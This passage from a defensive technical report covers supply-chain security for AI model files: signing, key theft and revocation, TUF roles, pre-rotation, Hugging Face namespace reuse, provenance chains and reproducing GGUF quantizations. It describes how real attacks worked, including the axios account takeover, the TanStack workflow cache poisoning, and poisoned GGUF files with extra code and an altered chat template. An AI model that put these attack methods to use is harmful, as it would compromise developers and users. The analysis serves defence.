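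Signatures also become less secure over time. Kleine-König points out in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that many of the kernel community's old signatures were made with SHA-1, which GnuPG no longer considers secure. He organised a key-signing session at a conference in Nice in May 2025.

LF Decentralized Trust, a Linux Foundation group, wants to replace this system because it does not scale and publicly reveals who knows whom. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a talk for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, proposes credentials that show a developer is a real, unique person without revealing who they are. These credentials would make it harder for one attacker to pose as many people.

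It would do less to stop an attack like the one on XZ, which prompted the work. In that attack, a developer using an invented identity spent two years earning control of a popular Linux utility and then added malicious code. A government willing to spend two years on an attack could also send a real person to get a credential.

Other projects have started vouching for accounts instead of keys. Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in early 2026 in response to a wave of worthless AI-generated contributions. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that a project keeps a list of people who may contribute and people it has blocked, and can read other projects' lists. Willison's *Vouch* notes that each project sets its own rules for who gets on the list. A careless project could therefore let a bad contributor into all the projects that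 read its list. Someone who steals a vouched account also gains the trust attached to it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) warns that restrictions of this kind can shut out honest newcomers.

People who publish models do not seem to have built a web of trust like the kernel's. One would be hard to start, because many people who make converted copies use pseudonyms and have never met. Dev could still sign a statement that a key belongs to whoever posts as "Ben", after asking Ben to publish the key's fingerprint from his account. Chen doesn't need Ben's legal name to tell whether the next file comes from the same person. But if an attacker controlled the account when the fingerprint was published, Dev would vouch for the attacker's key.

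### Vouching for files instead of people

Even with a perfect web of trust, Chen would only know whose key he has. People can instead sign statements about files they have examined. In cargo-crev, a tool for Rust programmers, a reviewer signs a record containing a package's digest, a rating, and how thoroughly they read the code and how well they understood it. Reviewers can also sign statements about how much they trust other reviewers. A user's software follows these trust statements from the user's own key and looks for reviews by the people it reaches.

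Each project using Mozilla's cargo-vet names the organisations whose reviews it accepts, instead of relying on a web of trust. This is easier to manage, but it leaves out reviewers who work alone.

Reviewers of models face the problem that nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. They can still examine a good deal:

| Component | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer can honestly sign |
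|---|---|---|
| Chat template, configuration and loading code | Read every line | "I found nothing harmful in these files" |
| Tokenizer | Compare it with the base model's | "These are the only differences" |
| Weight file | Check its format and look for extra data | "There is no program attached to this file" |
| Converted copy | Repeat the conversion | "I got the same bytes from these inputs" |
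| The running model | Run a test | "It got this score on this test" |

These statements cover some attacks that people have carried out, but they don't rule out a backdoor in the model, which is much harder to do. In the poisoned GGUF files of November 2026, a reviewer could have found the program after the weights and the new command in the template. The review would have to include the file's digest, because the attackers uploaded clean files first and changed them later.

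Fake identities are a problem here too, since they can be used to post large numbers of glowing reviews or warnings. If Chen's software blocks a model whenever a single reviewer objects, one reviewer tricked into signing a warning could be enough to keep him from using a genuine model. It would be safer to block only on warnings from reviewers he has chosen, and to treat other warnings as a reason to look more closely.

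Chat templates are probably the best place to start, because they are short enough to read and many converted models use the same one. The template is stored inside the GGUF file, whose digest differs from model to model, but software could extract the template and hash it separately. One careful review would then cover every file with that exact template. If Ben had added a few lines, the digest would no longer match, and Chen's software could show that nobody Chen trusts had reviewed the changed template.

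## Stolen, lost and replaced keys

All the checks so far assume that only Ana can sign with her key. If someone steals it, the thief's signatures will pass the same checks as hers, so her users need another way to learn which ones to reject. If she loses the key, she has to convince them that a new one is hers.

### What each thief can sign

A thief could take Ana's long-lived private key, her registry account, or control of the build workflow that signs her releases.

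| What the thief has | What the thief can sign | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's long-lived key | Any file, on their own computer | Every verifier drops the key |
| Ana's registry account | Nothing under her existing key, if she keeps it elsewhere; anything under a new key, if the registry lets the account add one | Ana recovers the account and removes any new key |
| Ana's build workflow | Any file, under the workflow's identity, while they can run code in it | Ana repairs the workflow |

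Someone who steals Ana's signing key can't upload to her repository, but can post a validly signed file anywhere else. If Ana signs keylessly with her email address, anyone who gets into that email account can sign as her until she recovers it.

The attack on axios in March 2026 was an account theft. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with roughly 100 million downloads a week. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* reports that the attacker took over the main developer's GitHub and npm accounts and changed an email address to lock him out. The attacker published two malicious versions at 00:21 and 01:00 UTC on 31 March, according to Datadog Security Labs. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* reports that the attack lasted just under three hours.

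Datadog found that the source code of version 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The attacker had only added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, made to look like a popular cryptography library. This dependency ran a script during installation that gave the attacker remote access to the computer. A thief in Ana's account could similarly leave her weights alone and change the base model named in her configuration file. Her signed manifest covers that file, so the check would fail for users who require her key.

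Reports differ on what the attacker stole. *Explained*, by the security company Halborn, describes a long-lived npm access token that still worked even though the project had also set up trusted publishing. The changed email address suggests that the attacker controlled the whole account. Either way, adding a safer publishing method gives little protection while the old one still works.

The registry's records showed few signs of the theft. The malicious 0.30.4 and the maintainers' own 0.30.3 came from the same account name, and both lacked provenance. Santos-Grueiro found that the account's email address differed between them. A rule that compared addresses would have flagged both malicious versions, but it would also have raised 17 more alerts in 12 packages across his samples. An attacker who controls an account can also evade such a rule by leaving the address unchanged.

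### A hijacked workflow with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack didn't start with a stolen password or signing key. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the main project's permissions.
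2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows share to save time.
3. The real release workflow later loaded those files. The attacker's code searched the workflow's memory for the token that proved its identity, then used the token to publish packages.

The resulting provenance named the correct repository, workflow file and branch, and every signature was valid, so even a user who had pinned the workflow's full identity would have accepted the malicious packages. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

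Kurmi (2026), of the company that detected the attack, reported that the packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this and rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which requires a hosted build service that signs its records. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from altering another's cache or reaching the signing credentials. SLSA has an interest in defending its own levels, but the written requirements for Level 3 rule out the second and third steps of the attack. They don't cover the first, a mistake in the project's own settings.

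Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because a test found a problem after the packages had been released. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published from a failed run. This could have exposed the attack within minutes, though an attacker who knew about the alert would try to make the run succeed.

An attacker who steals an account can also take control of a project's build workflow. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to add malicious code to several repositories without review. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reports that the attacker then triggered the build workflows and published at least 32 packages with valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro's survey of npm malware reports since April 2023 includes 119 malicious package versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

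Ana should therefore treat anyone who can change her workflow, or put files where it will read them, as someone who might sign in her name. Signing through a workflow is still often better than keeping a key on her laptop, because an intruder can no longer sign once she shuts them out of the workflow, while a thief who has copied her key still has it.

### Forty days with a stolen key

Suppose Ana signs version 1 of her adapter with a long-lived key on day −100. On day 0, a thief copies the key from her laptop. She doesn't notice, and signs version 2 with the same key on day 5. On day 10, the thief signs a poisoned adapter. Ana discovers and reports the theft on day 40.

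Whoever makes a signature also chooses its date, so the thief can date the poisoned adapter's signature "day −50". If Ben still accepts signatures dated before day 0, he will accept this one. Without independent evidence of when a signature was made, he can't tell the poisoned adapter from a genuine old release, and every signature ever made with the key is in doubt.

The signature files in the robot software system built by Qin and colleagues have a `signed_at` field, but the signature doesn't cover it. Anyone could change the date without the key, and the signature would still be valid. Including the date in the signed data would prevent this, but someone who had stolen the key could still sign a false date.

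A trusted timestamp solves this. Ana's program sends a digest of her signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. An entry in a transparency log works too, because the log records when it received the signature. On day 10, the thief can get a timestamp for that day but not for day −50, unless the authority is dishonest or has lost its own key.

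With a cutoff of day 0, Ben's verifier can sort the three files:

| File | Date the signer wrote | Trusted time | Ben's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Day −100 | Day −100 | Accept |
| Version 2 | Day 5 | Day 5 | Reject until Ana signs it again |
| Poisoned adapter | Day −50 | Day 10 | Reject |

The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the file. Otherwise the thief could take an old file that already had a timestamp, such as an unsafe draft, and sign it with the stolen key. Ana also has to get the timestamp when she signs, because one requested on day 41 shows only that version 1 existed on day 41. And Ben has to reject later signatures that have no timestamp, or the thief can leave it out.

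Ana also has to choose the cutoff, and she may never learn when the theft happened. If she picks day 40, the day of her report, Ben will accept the poisoned adapter. If she finds the forgery in the log and picks day 10, he will reject that file but accept anything else the thief signed in the ten days before. The safest choice is the last day on which she is sure nobody else had the key. The main drawback of an early cutoff is that she has to re-sign some genuine releases, after comparing them with copies the thief could not have changed.

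If the thief had got into the email account that Ana uses for keyless signing, she would have no long-lived key to revoke. She would ask verifiers to reject signatures logged under her address between day 0 and the day she recovered the account, and then keep using the same address. A plain list of allowed identities can't exclude a range of dates, so Ben's software would need a rule to do that.

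### Revocation and offline verifiers

Ana's report on day 40 protects only the people it reaches. A certificate authority publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, and online verifiers check it regularly. After the theft, these verifiers keep accepting the stolen key for at most the time Ana took to discover the theft plus the time between checks.

Verifiers without a connection can take much longer to receive a revocation. In the system Qin and colleagues describe, operators have to delete a stolen key from every robot installation, so the exposure is all the packages the thief can sign multiplied by all the installations that still trust the key. An operator who can visit 50 installations a day would need 20 days for 1,000 of them, so the last would trust Ana's stolen key until day 60, and any that nobody visited would continue to trust it.

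The registry limits a key thief a little because it doesn't allow anyone to replace a published version. The thief has to publish a new version, which people may notice.

Mirrors also cause delays. Kalu and Davis point out that these copies of a registry can fall behind the original. If Chen's employer copied part of the registry on day 30, the copy could include the poisoned adapter, posted under another account, but not the revocation. Anyone who carries model files into a closed network should bring the latest list of revoked keys each time.

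An attacker who controls Ben's connection can also block the list, so his software has no way to check whether Ana has posted a warning about her key. If it accepts files whenever it can't reach the list, the attacker can get it to accept files signed with a stolen key, but if it refuses them, any network fault stops Ben from working.

Revocation also can't undo what people have already done with a file. If Ben merged the poisoned adapter into a model on day 20 and signed the result with his own key, Chen's verifier would still accept the merged model after Ana revoked her key.

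Ana also needs a way to issue the revocation. If she must sign it with the key itself, she can't revoke a key she has lost. GnuPG therefore creates a revocation statement with each new key, and she can store the statement somewhere else. Anyone who steals the statement can disable her key but can't use it to sign anything.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software update systems that assumes some keys will be stolen. One goal of its specification is to limit the damage from each theft. TUF divides signing between roles and forbids using keys on connected, automated systems for any role that users ultimately rely on.

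The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles. Their definitions below come partly from Uptane, a version of the framework for vehicles.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief with enough of its keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many must sign | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of the released files | Approve poisoned files, but normally not deliver them without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
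| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together | Little alone; with the timestamp key, combine lists that don't belong together |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Hide new releases for a while |

This timestamp role has nothing to do with the authority that dates signatures. Its file is a short-lived notice of what is current.

Ben's software comes with a copy of the root file. To update a model, it checks for newer root files, fetches the timestamp file to find the latest snapshot, and uses the snapshot to find the right list of targets. It then downloads the model and compares its digest with the one on that list. At each step it checks that enough keys have signed, that the version number has not gone down, and that the file has not expired.

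Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide a revocation. Suppose the registry signs a timestamp file on day 39 and replaces Ana's key on day 40. An attacker who controls Ben's connection can keep sending him the old file. If the file expires after seven days, his software will reject it after day 46 and stop updating, which should make him suspicious.

Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer’s implementation of The Update Framework* gives a default expiry of 52 weeks for all files, which in this example would let the attacker continue until day 403. Red Hat recommends shorter periods. Its product uses the framework to distribute the public keys and certificates of its Sigstore services, including Fulcio, Rekor and the timestamp authority, so verifiers can learn about new keys for those services too.

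Short expiry times are awkward on a closed network, where a verifier will reject good files unless somebody brings in fresh metadata. If a courier comes once a month, the timestamp file has to stay valid for at least a month. Finding people to look after the keys is harder than meeting the computing requirements, which are small. Qin and colleagues measured about 5 KB of metadata per publisher and 11 milliseconds for the first update.

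To replace a stolen key for any other role, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists its replacement. When the root keys themselves change, the specification, The Update Framework (2026), requires signatures made with both the old and the new ones. If S is the set of keys that have validly signed the new file, Ben's software accepts it when:

- S includes at least t_old of the keys in the old root file, and
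- S includes at least t_new of the keys in the new root file.

Suppose root file 1 lists keys A, B and C and requires signatures from any two of them. A thief steals C. The other two holders write root file 2, which lists A, B and a new key D, and sign it with A and B. Both keys are on both lists, so the file has the two signatures it needs from each. The thief can't get a rival file accepted with C alone, because it would need two of the old keys, but a thief who had both B and C could take over.

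Root files are numbered, and old ones stay available. A laptop that still has file 1 can fetch files 2, 3 and 4 in order and check each against the one before. This helps people who have been offline for a long time, but the holders must keep their retired keys secret or destroy them, because a thief who later collected retired keys A and B could still write a false file 2 for that laptop.

The framework also lets the targets role delegate part of its work. A model registry could give Ana's key authority over names that start with "ana/" and replace the key if she lost it. Ana would not have to run all four roles herself, but her users would again depend on the registry to assign her name to the right key.

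### Two keys out of three

A rule that requires two of three keys is called a 2-of-3 threshold. If each key has a 2% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least two is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.0004 × 0.98 + 0.000008 = 0.001184

That is about 0.12%, or one-seventeenth of the risk with a single key.

In practice the thefts are rarely independent. Ana might keep all three keys in one password manager, or three colleagues might use the same vulnerable laptop. As a simple model, let c be the chance of an event that exposes all three keys at once, and r the chance that a thief takes a given key separately when no such event happens. If each key's total risk stays at 2%, then c + (1 − c)r = 0.02, and the chance of losing at least two is:

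c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

| Share of each key's 2% risk that comes from a shared event | Chance that thieves get at least two keys |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.21% |
| 25% | 0.57% |
| 50% | 1.03% |
| All | 2.00% |

Even when only a quarter of the risk is shared, the threshold fails almost five times as often as in the first calculation. Ana would gain more by moving one key to a different kind of device in a different building than by adding a fourth key to the same password manager.

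Thresholds also help against loss. If each key independently has a 2% chance of being lost, Ana has the same 0.12% chance of losing at least two and being unable to sign. If she required all three keys, the chance of independent thefts taking all of them would be only 0.0008%, but she would have a 5.9% chance of losing at least one and being unable to sign.

Qin and colleagues tested 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules against the same five simulated attacks as their single-key system, and the refusal rates did not improve. A threshold is meant to protect against the use of a stolen key that the robots still trust, and none of the five attacks used one. With three signers, the signature file grew from 457 to 1,200 bytes, and checking took about two and a half times as long.

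A threshold also doesn't protect against a hijacked build workflow if the signers don't check what they sign. If two people approve whatever the workflow gives them, an attacker who controls it gets both signatures without stealing either key.

### Replacing a pinned key

Many publishers have only one key, and their users have pinned it. If Ana gets a new laptop and starts signing with a new key, Chen's software will warn him, and most such warnings are false alarms. She can prevent the warning with a rotation statement, a short message that names the new key and is signed with the old one. Chen's software checks the signature against the pinned key and saves the new key without warning him.

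This works for a planned change, but fails in two common emergencies. If the old key was lost when the laptop broke, Ana can't sign the statement. If a thief has the old key, the thief can sign a statement first. On day 10, for example, the thief could name one of their own keys as Ana's new key. When Ana signs a genuine statement on day 40, Chen's software will reject it because it has already replaced her old key with the thief's. A public log would show both statements, but both signatures are valid and the thief's came first.

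Ana can prevent this by committing to her next key in advance, which is often called pre-rotation:

1. She generates two key pairs, K1 and K2. She signs with K1 and stores K2's private key offline.
2. With her first release, she publishes K1's public key and the digest of K2's public key. Chen's software saves both.
3. To rotate, she publishes K2's public key and the digest of a third key, K3, and signs this statement with K2.
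4. Chen's software hashes K2 and compares the result with the saved digest. If they match and the signature is valid, it replaces K1 with K2 and saves the digest of K3.

A thief who has K1 can't supply a different key that matches the saved digest, and can't sign with K2. Chen's software must also refuse any attempt to use K1 to change the digest.

| What happens | Old key signs the new one | Commitment to the next key |
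|---|---|---|
| Ana loses K1 | She can't rotate | She rotates to K2 |
| A thief takes K1 and acts first | The thief's key replaces hers | The thief can't rotate, and Ana can |
| Ana loses K2 | No effect, as there is no K2 | She can still sign, but can't rotate |
| A thief takes both keys | The thief can rotate | The thief can rotate |

The thief can still sign poisoned files with K1 until the rotation reaches each user. New users have less protection. Someone who first downloads a release from the thief on day 20 has no earlier digest to compare, and the thief can offer a false one. The method also depends on Ana keeping the two keys apart.

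She could also keep a backup of each key, though every copy is another that could be stolen. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide for companies that manage connected devices, recommends keeping the root and targets keys in separate files, so that more people can sign releases without access to the root key. If they lose the targets key, the holder of the root key can authorise a new one. Qin and colleagues' system has no way to do this, so the publisher has to sign every package again and each operator has to install the new key by hand.

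If Ana has lost everything, she has to create a new key and persuade people that it is hers, for example with a notice on her website or statements from colleagues who know her. Her users' software will warn them about the new key just as it would about a thief's. The registry could vouch for the new key, but then someone who stole her account could ask the registry to vouch for theirs.

### Names that change hands

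A name can also pass to a new owner without theft. When somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse*, written for Unit 42.

In the simpler version, Ana deletes her account, and programs that ask for ana/adapter get an error. A stranger then registers "ana" and uploads a poisoned model called "adapter", which the programs load without an error.

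If Ana moves her adapter to a company's account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. If she then deletes her old account, a stranger can register her username and upload a model under the adapter's old name. That model takes priority over the redirect, so her users' programs switch to the stranger's files without any visible error.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, which lets customers deploy selected models directly from Hugging Face. Google still listed several models as verified after their authors had deleted their accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with code that opened a connection to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, which had limited permissions. A similar test worked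 on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The scan would miss a model if somebody deleted an account and a stranger registered the name before the next scan, because the account would appear to exist. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions no change by either company. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

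After an earlier report about renamed accounts, Hugging Face told the security company Legit Security that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models, according to The Information. But the system had missed "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had over 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face blocked the name by hand after Legit Security reported it, as the company describes in *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking Attack*.

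Other services also reuse names. GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available after 90 days. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined links to servers that connect AI models to outside tools. Of 1,379 links that no longer worked, 212 (about 15%) pointed to GitHub account names that anyone could register.

Such attacks may still be rare. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a registry of the same kind of servers for 89 days and found that 764 names disappeared and came back. Nearly all returned with identical contents, which looks more like a technical fault than a change of owner. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a stranger would need control of that account or domain to take over the name. But the study did not track ownership, so it can't rule out a takeover.

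A registry could refuse to reissue any name under which somebody had published files, but this would retire many names. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 apps deleted from Hugging Face over 30 days in 2025, out of about 939,000. The registry could instead reserve only the full name of each published model, such as ana/adapter, and let the account name "ana" be reused. A newcomer could then register "ana", but nobody could replace the previous owner's models.

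Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend giving the identifier of a specific commit, a saved state of the repository. Git computes that identifier from the contents, so a stranger's new repository won't contain a matching commit and the download will fail. But with a fixed version, the user stops receiving updates, including security fixes. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest keeping a checked copy in the user's own storage.

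A pinned key also helps, because the new owner of "ana" doesn't have Ana's private key. With keyless signing, however, the pinned identity is a name that someone else can acquire. If Ana deletes her GitHub account, a stranger can later register her username, create a workflow at the same location and sign under the same identity. If she lets example.org expire, whoever buys it can sign as ana@example.org. For workflows, Fulcio's certificates also include GitHub's permanent numbers for the repository and its owner. These numbers don't pass to a new account, so a verifier that pins them as well as the names can detect the change.

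## Provenance chains through fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Even when Chen has the right key for Ben, Ben's signed manifest gives Chen no evidence about the base model or Ana's adapter. Ben can provide some evidence with attestations, which are signed statements about a file identified by its digest. An attestation about how a file was made lists the digests of the output and inputs, the process and the signer. Two attestations are linked in a provenance chain when the output of one is an input of the other.

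### From the base model to Ben's file

The chain behind Ben's file needs four attestations. The digests here are invented and shortened. To keep the example short, Ben's merging step also writes the result in GGUF format.

| Output | Inputs | Process | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 4b1d | None listed | Training | The base model's developer |
| Ana's adapter, e2f6 | Base model, 4b1d; Ana's training data, 90c3 | Fine-tuning | Ana |
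| Merged model, 77aa | Base model, 4b1d; Ana's adapter, e2f6 | Merging | Ben |
| Quantized file, d05e | Merged model, 77aa; importance matrix, 3f18 | Quantizing to about 4 bits | Ben |

The importance matrix is a file of statistics about which weights matter most. Ben computes it by running the model on sample text, and the quantizer uses it to identify where errors would do the most harm.

In the provenance format from SLSA, the last attestation might look like this:

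```
subject                quantized file      sha256  d05e...31c7
buildType              GGUF quantization
externalParameters     type: Q4_K_M
resolvedDependencies   merged model        sha256  77aa...0f92
                       importance matrix   sha256  3f18...c6d4
builder.id             Ben's laptop
```

The subject is the output, the external parameters are the choices Ben made, and the resolved dependencies are the inputs. The builder is the machine or service that did the work. SLSA keeps the builder separate from the signer because one signer may sign for several builders. Under SLSA, verifiers should accept only particular signer-builder pairs. For example, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's.

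### Chen's check, link by link

Chen has downloaded only Ben's file. His software works backwards from it:

1. It hashes the file and gets d05e. It finds the attestation with that output and checks that Ben's pinned key signed it.
2. That attestation lists the merged model, 77aa, as an input. The software finds the attestation whose output is 77aa, and checks Ben's signature again.
3. The merged model has two inputs. For e2f6, the software finds Ana's attestation and checks her key. For 4b1d, it finds the developer's attestation and checks the developer's key.
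4. It compares Ana's inputs with Ben's. Both list 4b1d, so Ben says he merged her adapter into the same version of the base model that she says she trained it for.
5. It stops at the base model, the training data and the importance matrix, because nobody has published attestations for anything further back.

The software computes a digest only in step 1. After that, it compares digests inside signed statements because Chen doesn't have the other files. He can conclude that Ana issued e2f6 and that Ben claims to have used it.

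A signature check alone would accept any process that Ben signed, so SLSA also recommends comparing each attestation with what the verifier expects. If Ben normally quantizes on a hosted build service, an attestation that names his laptop is a reason to stop and ask him. The guidance, from a draft of version 1.0, also suggests checking the inputs recursively, but says a verifier will almost always need some rule for leaving branches out.

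### Missing links, false parents and merges

Suppose Ben publishes an attestation for the quantized file but not for the merge. Chen's software finds no attestation for the merged model's digest, 77aa, so the chain ends one step above the file. Every signature is still valid. Chen can't tell whether Ben didn't bother to publish the attestation or is hiding what he merged.

A working draft from SLSA at least makes such gaps explicit. Under the draft, companies that bring other people's software into their own systems record whether the original publisher's provenance passed a check, was not checked, or was never provided. A component with no upstream provenance can still reach the draft's highest level, so Chen would need a stricter rule if he wanted an unbroken chain.

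A falsely declared parent is harder to detect. Ben could train a poisoned adapter, merge it into the base model, and list the input as Ana's e2f6, a digest he can copy without her key. All the signatures would pass and all the digests would match, because Ana's attestation is genuine and only Ben's claim about the input is false.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about quantized files. Ben's signature proves that somebody with his key issued the file, but only Ben vouches that it was faithfully produced from the base model and Ana's adapter.

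Falsely listing Ana's adapter as a parent can also hurt her. If Ben's file turns out to be harmful, the chain will point to her adapter, and she cannot stop people from listing it.

Honest mistakes are easier to catch. Ben's software might download a newer version of the base model than the one Ana used. Step 4 will show the difference if his attestation gives the digest of the file he loaded, but not if it gives only the base model's name.

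Many people also merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, which turns the chain into a branching graph. The attestation then has to list each parent, the merging method and each parent's share, because a 60/40 mix gives different weights from a 40/60 mix. Anyone verifying the merged model has to check every branch. If each of five parents independently has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If every ancestor is a merge of two models, the tenth generation back can contain up to 1,024 models, though in practice many would be the same few base models.

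A parent that Ben leaves out of the list is very hard to detect because no digest points to it. SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing the inputs, even at Build Level 3. Its levels also apply to one build at a time, because if every input had to meet the same level, nobody could reach it until all their suppliers had. This is a sensible way to get people started, but Ben's build could meet a high level while Ana's adapter had no provenance at all.

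### Four record formats

Ben could also use one of three other formats. The first is a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), which is an inventory of a model's components and datasets. The best-known ML-BOM format comes from CycloneDX, a project of the security foundation OWASP. The second is the manifest from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a signed record of how somebody made a file, with a list of the "ingredients" that went into it. C2PA designed it mainly for photos, video and sound. The third is an internet draft by R. Sharif on attesting the whole life of an AI model, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

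| Format | What it can record about Ben's conversion | What it leaves optional or out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | Digests of output and inputs, process, parameters, builder | A complete list of inputs; the importance matrix and build settings | Version 1.2, current in June 2026 |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | The model's components and datasets | The importance matrix and build settings | Published standard, ECMA-424 |
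| C2PA manifest | Digest of the output, ingredients, actions taken | Any fields specific to quantization | Published specification, first released in 2022 and revised since |
| IETF draft | Digests of the source weights, quantized file and quantization program; permitted error for each layer | The importance matrix; the settings needed to rebuild the program | Individual draft, version 01, 26 August 2026 |

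SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 for a two-week public review in November 2025 and finalized it without changes. SLSA still listed 1.2 as current in June 2026. SLSA's *What's new* describes a working draft with two more sets of levels, one for the machines that run builds and one for third-party dependencies. Neither is part of the approved specification.

The IETF draft is at a much earlier stage. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and Liu and Tsai note that it does not belong to an official IETF stream.

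An ML-BOM and a provenance record serve different purposes. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredient list on a food packet, and its own guidelines to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the list believable. C2PA manifests fit merges awkwardly because each manifest can have only one parent ingredient. This works for a photo edited from an earlier photo, but somebody who merged four models would have to list them as components.

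SLSA's format is probably the best fit for Ben. Liu and Tsai point out that it already has general fields that could hold the importance matrix and the build settings. It lacks rules for quantization that would make those fields compulsory. Even with such rules, others would have to take Ben's word for what the record says unless somebody could test it.

### Re-deriving popular GGUF files

One test, re-derivation, repeats the conversion from its declared inputs and compares the digest of the result with Ben's. Some software projects do this routinely. In one release of Debian, a Linux system, more than 96% of the packages are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt.

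Liu and Tsai checked how many quantized models offer enough information for this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that had no GGUF weight file. For each of the other 198, they looked for the source weights, the quantizer's version, any importance matrix, and the build environment (the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantizer).

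None of the 198 recorded all four. GGUF has no field for the quantizer's version or build environment, so checking the files themselves could not have given any other result. Publishers could have put the information on their model cards instead. Nineteen cards gave the quantizer's version, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. No card gave the compiler, the type of processor or the floating-point setting.

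The other inputs were easier to find. The source weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 repositories (75%) if the declared base model counts as the source, or for 111 (56%) if the repository itself must contain a full-precision copy. The higher figure overstates availability for files like Ben's, because the declared base model does not include Ana's changes.

They then tried to reproduce eight published files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. The source weights, importance matrices and version numbers were available. This table shows the results on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. A tensor is one array of weights, and a file matches only if all its tensors do.

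| Model | Version | Tensors matching with the model card's information | Tensors matching with the missing recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 170 of 339 | No recipe missing |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
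| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | 339 of 339 | No recipe missing |

The model card's information was enough for one file out of eight. With the recipe and the right floating-point setting, seven matched.

The recipe is the choice of precision for each tensor. The model cards listed only "Q4_K_M" or "Q8_0", the names of standard presets, but the publisher had stored some tensors at a different precision from the preset. Liu and Tsai copied the choices from the published file's header. They also tried all 23 of the publisher's versions of the smallest model. All of them matched when Liu and Tsai used the recipe, but none did when they used only the preset name.

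The quantizer's default build had the right floating-point setting on x86 but not on ARM, the type of processor in recent Macs. Even with the setting corrected on ARM, only five of the eight files matched. Two 8-bit files each differed in one tensor because the two types of processor stored blocks of zeros with different codes. This changed the bytes, and therefore the digests, even though the numbers were equal.

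The 4-bit version of the 7B model was the only file that none of the six configurations reproduced. Its publisher had used an older release of the quantizer, which adapts to the exact processor it is built on.

Seven out of eight is encouraging, but it is not an estimate for the whole registry, because all four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most. The comparison also covers only the weights. Liu and Tsai excluded the metadata because the quantizer writes the importance matrix's file path on the publisher's disk there. The metadata also contains the chat template, so Chen would need to compare the template separately with Ana's or the base model's.

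### Why the bytes change

Computers round the results of arithmetic, and small differences in rounding can change a quantized file. To calculate a × b + c, a program can multiply, round, add and round again. Many processors can also do both operations at once and round only at the end, which programmers call floating-point contraction. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201, so the answer is 0 if the computer rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end.

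The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, sets a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a whole number to be multiplied by that scale. It tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps.

Suppose one build chooses a scale of 0.1000 and another chooses 0.1001. For a weight of 0.6503:

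- 0.6503 / 0.1000 = 6.503, which rounds to 7
- 0.6503 / 0.1001 = 6.497, which rounds to 6
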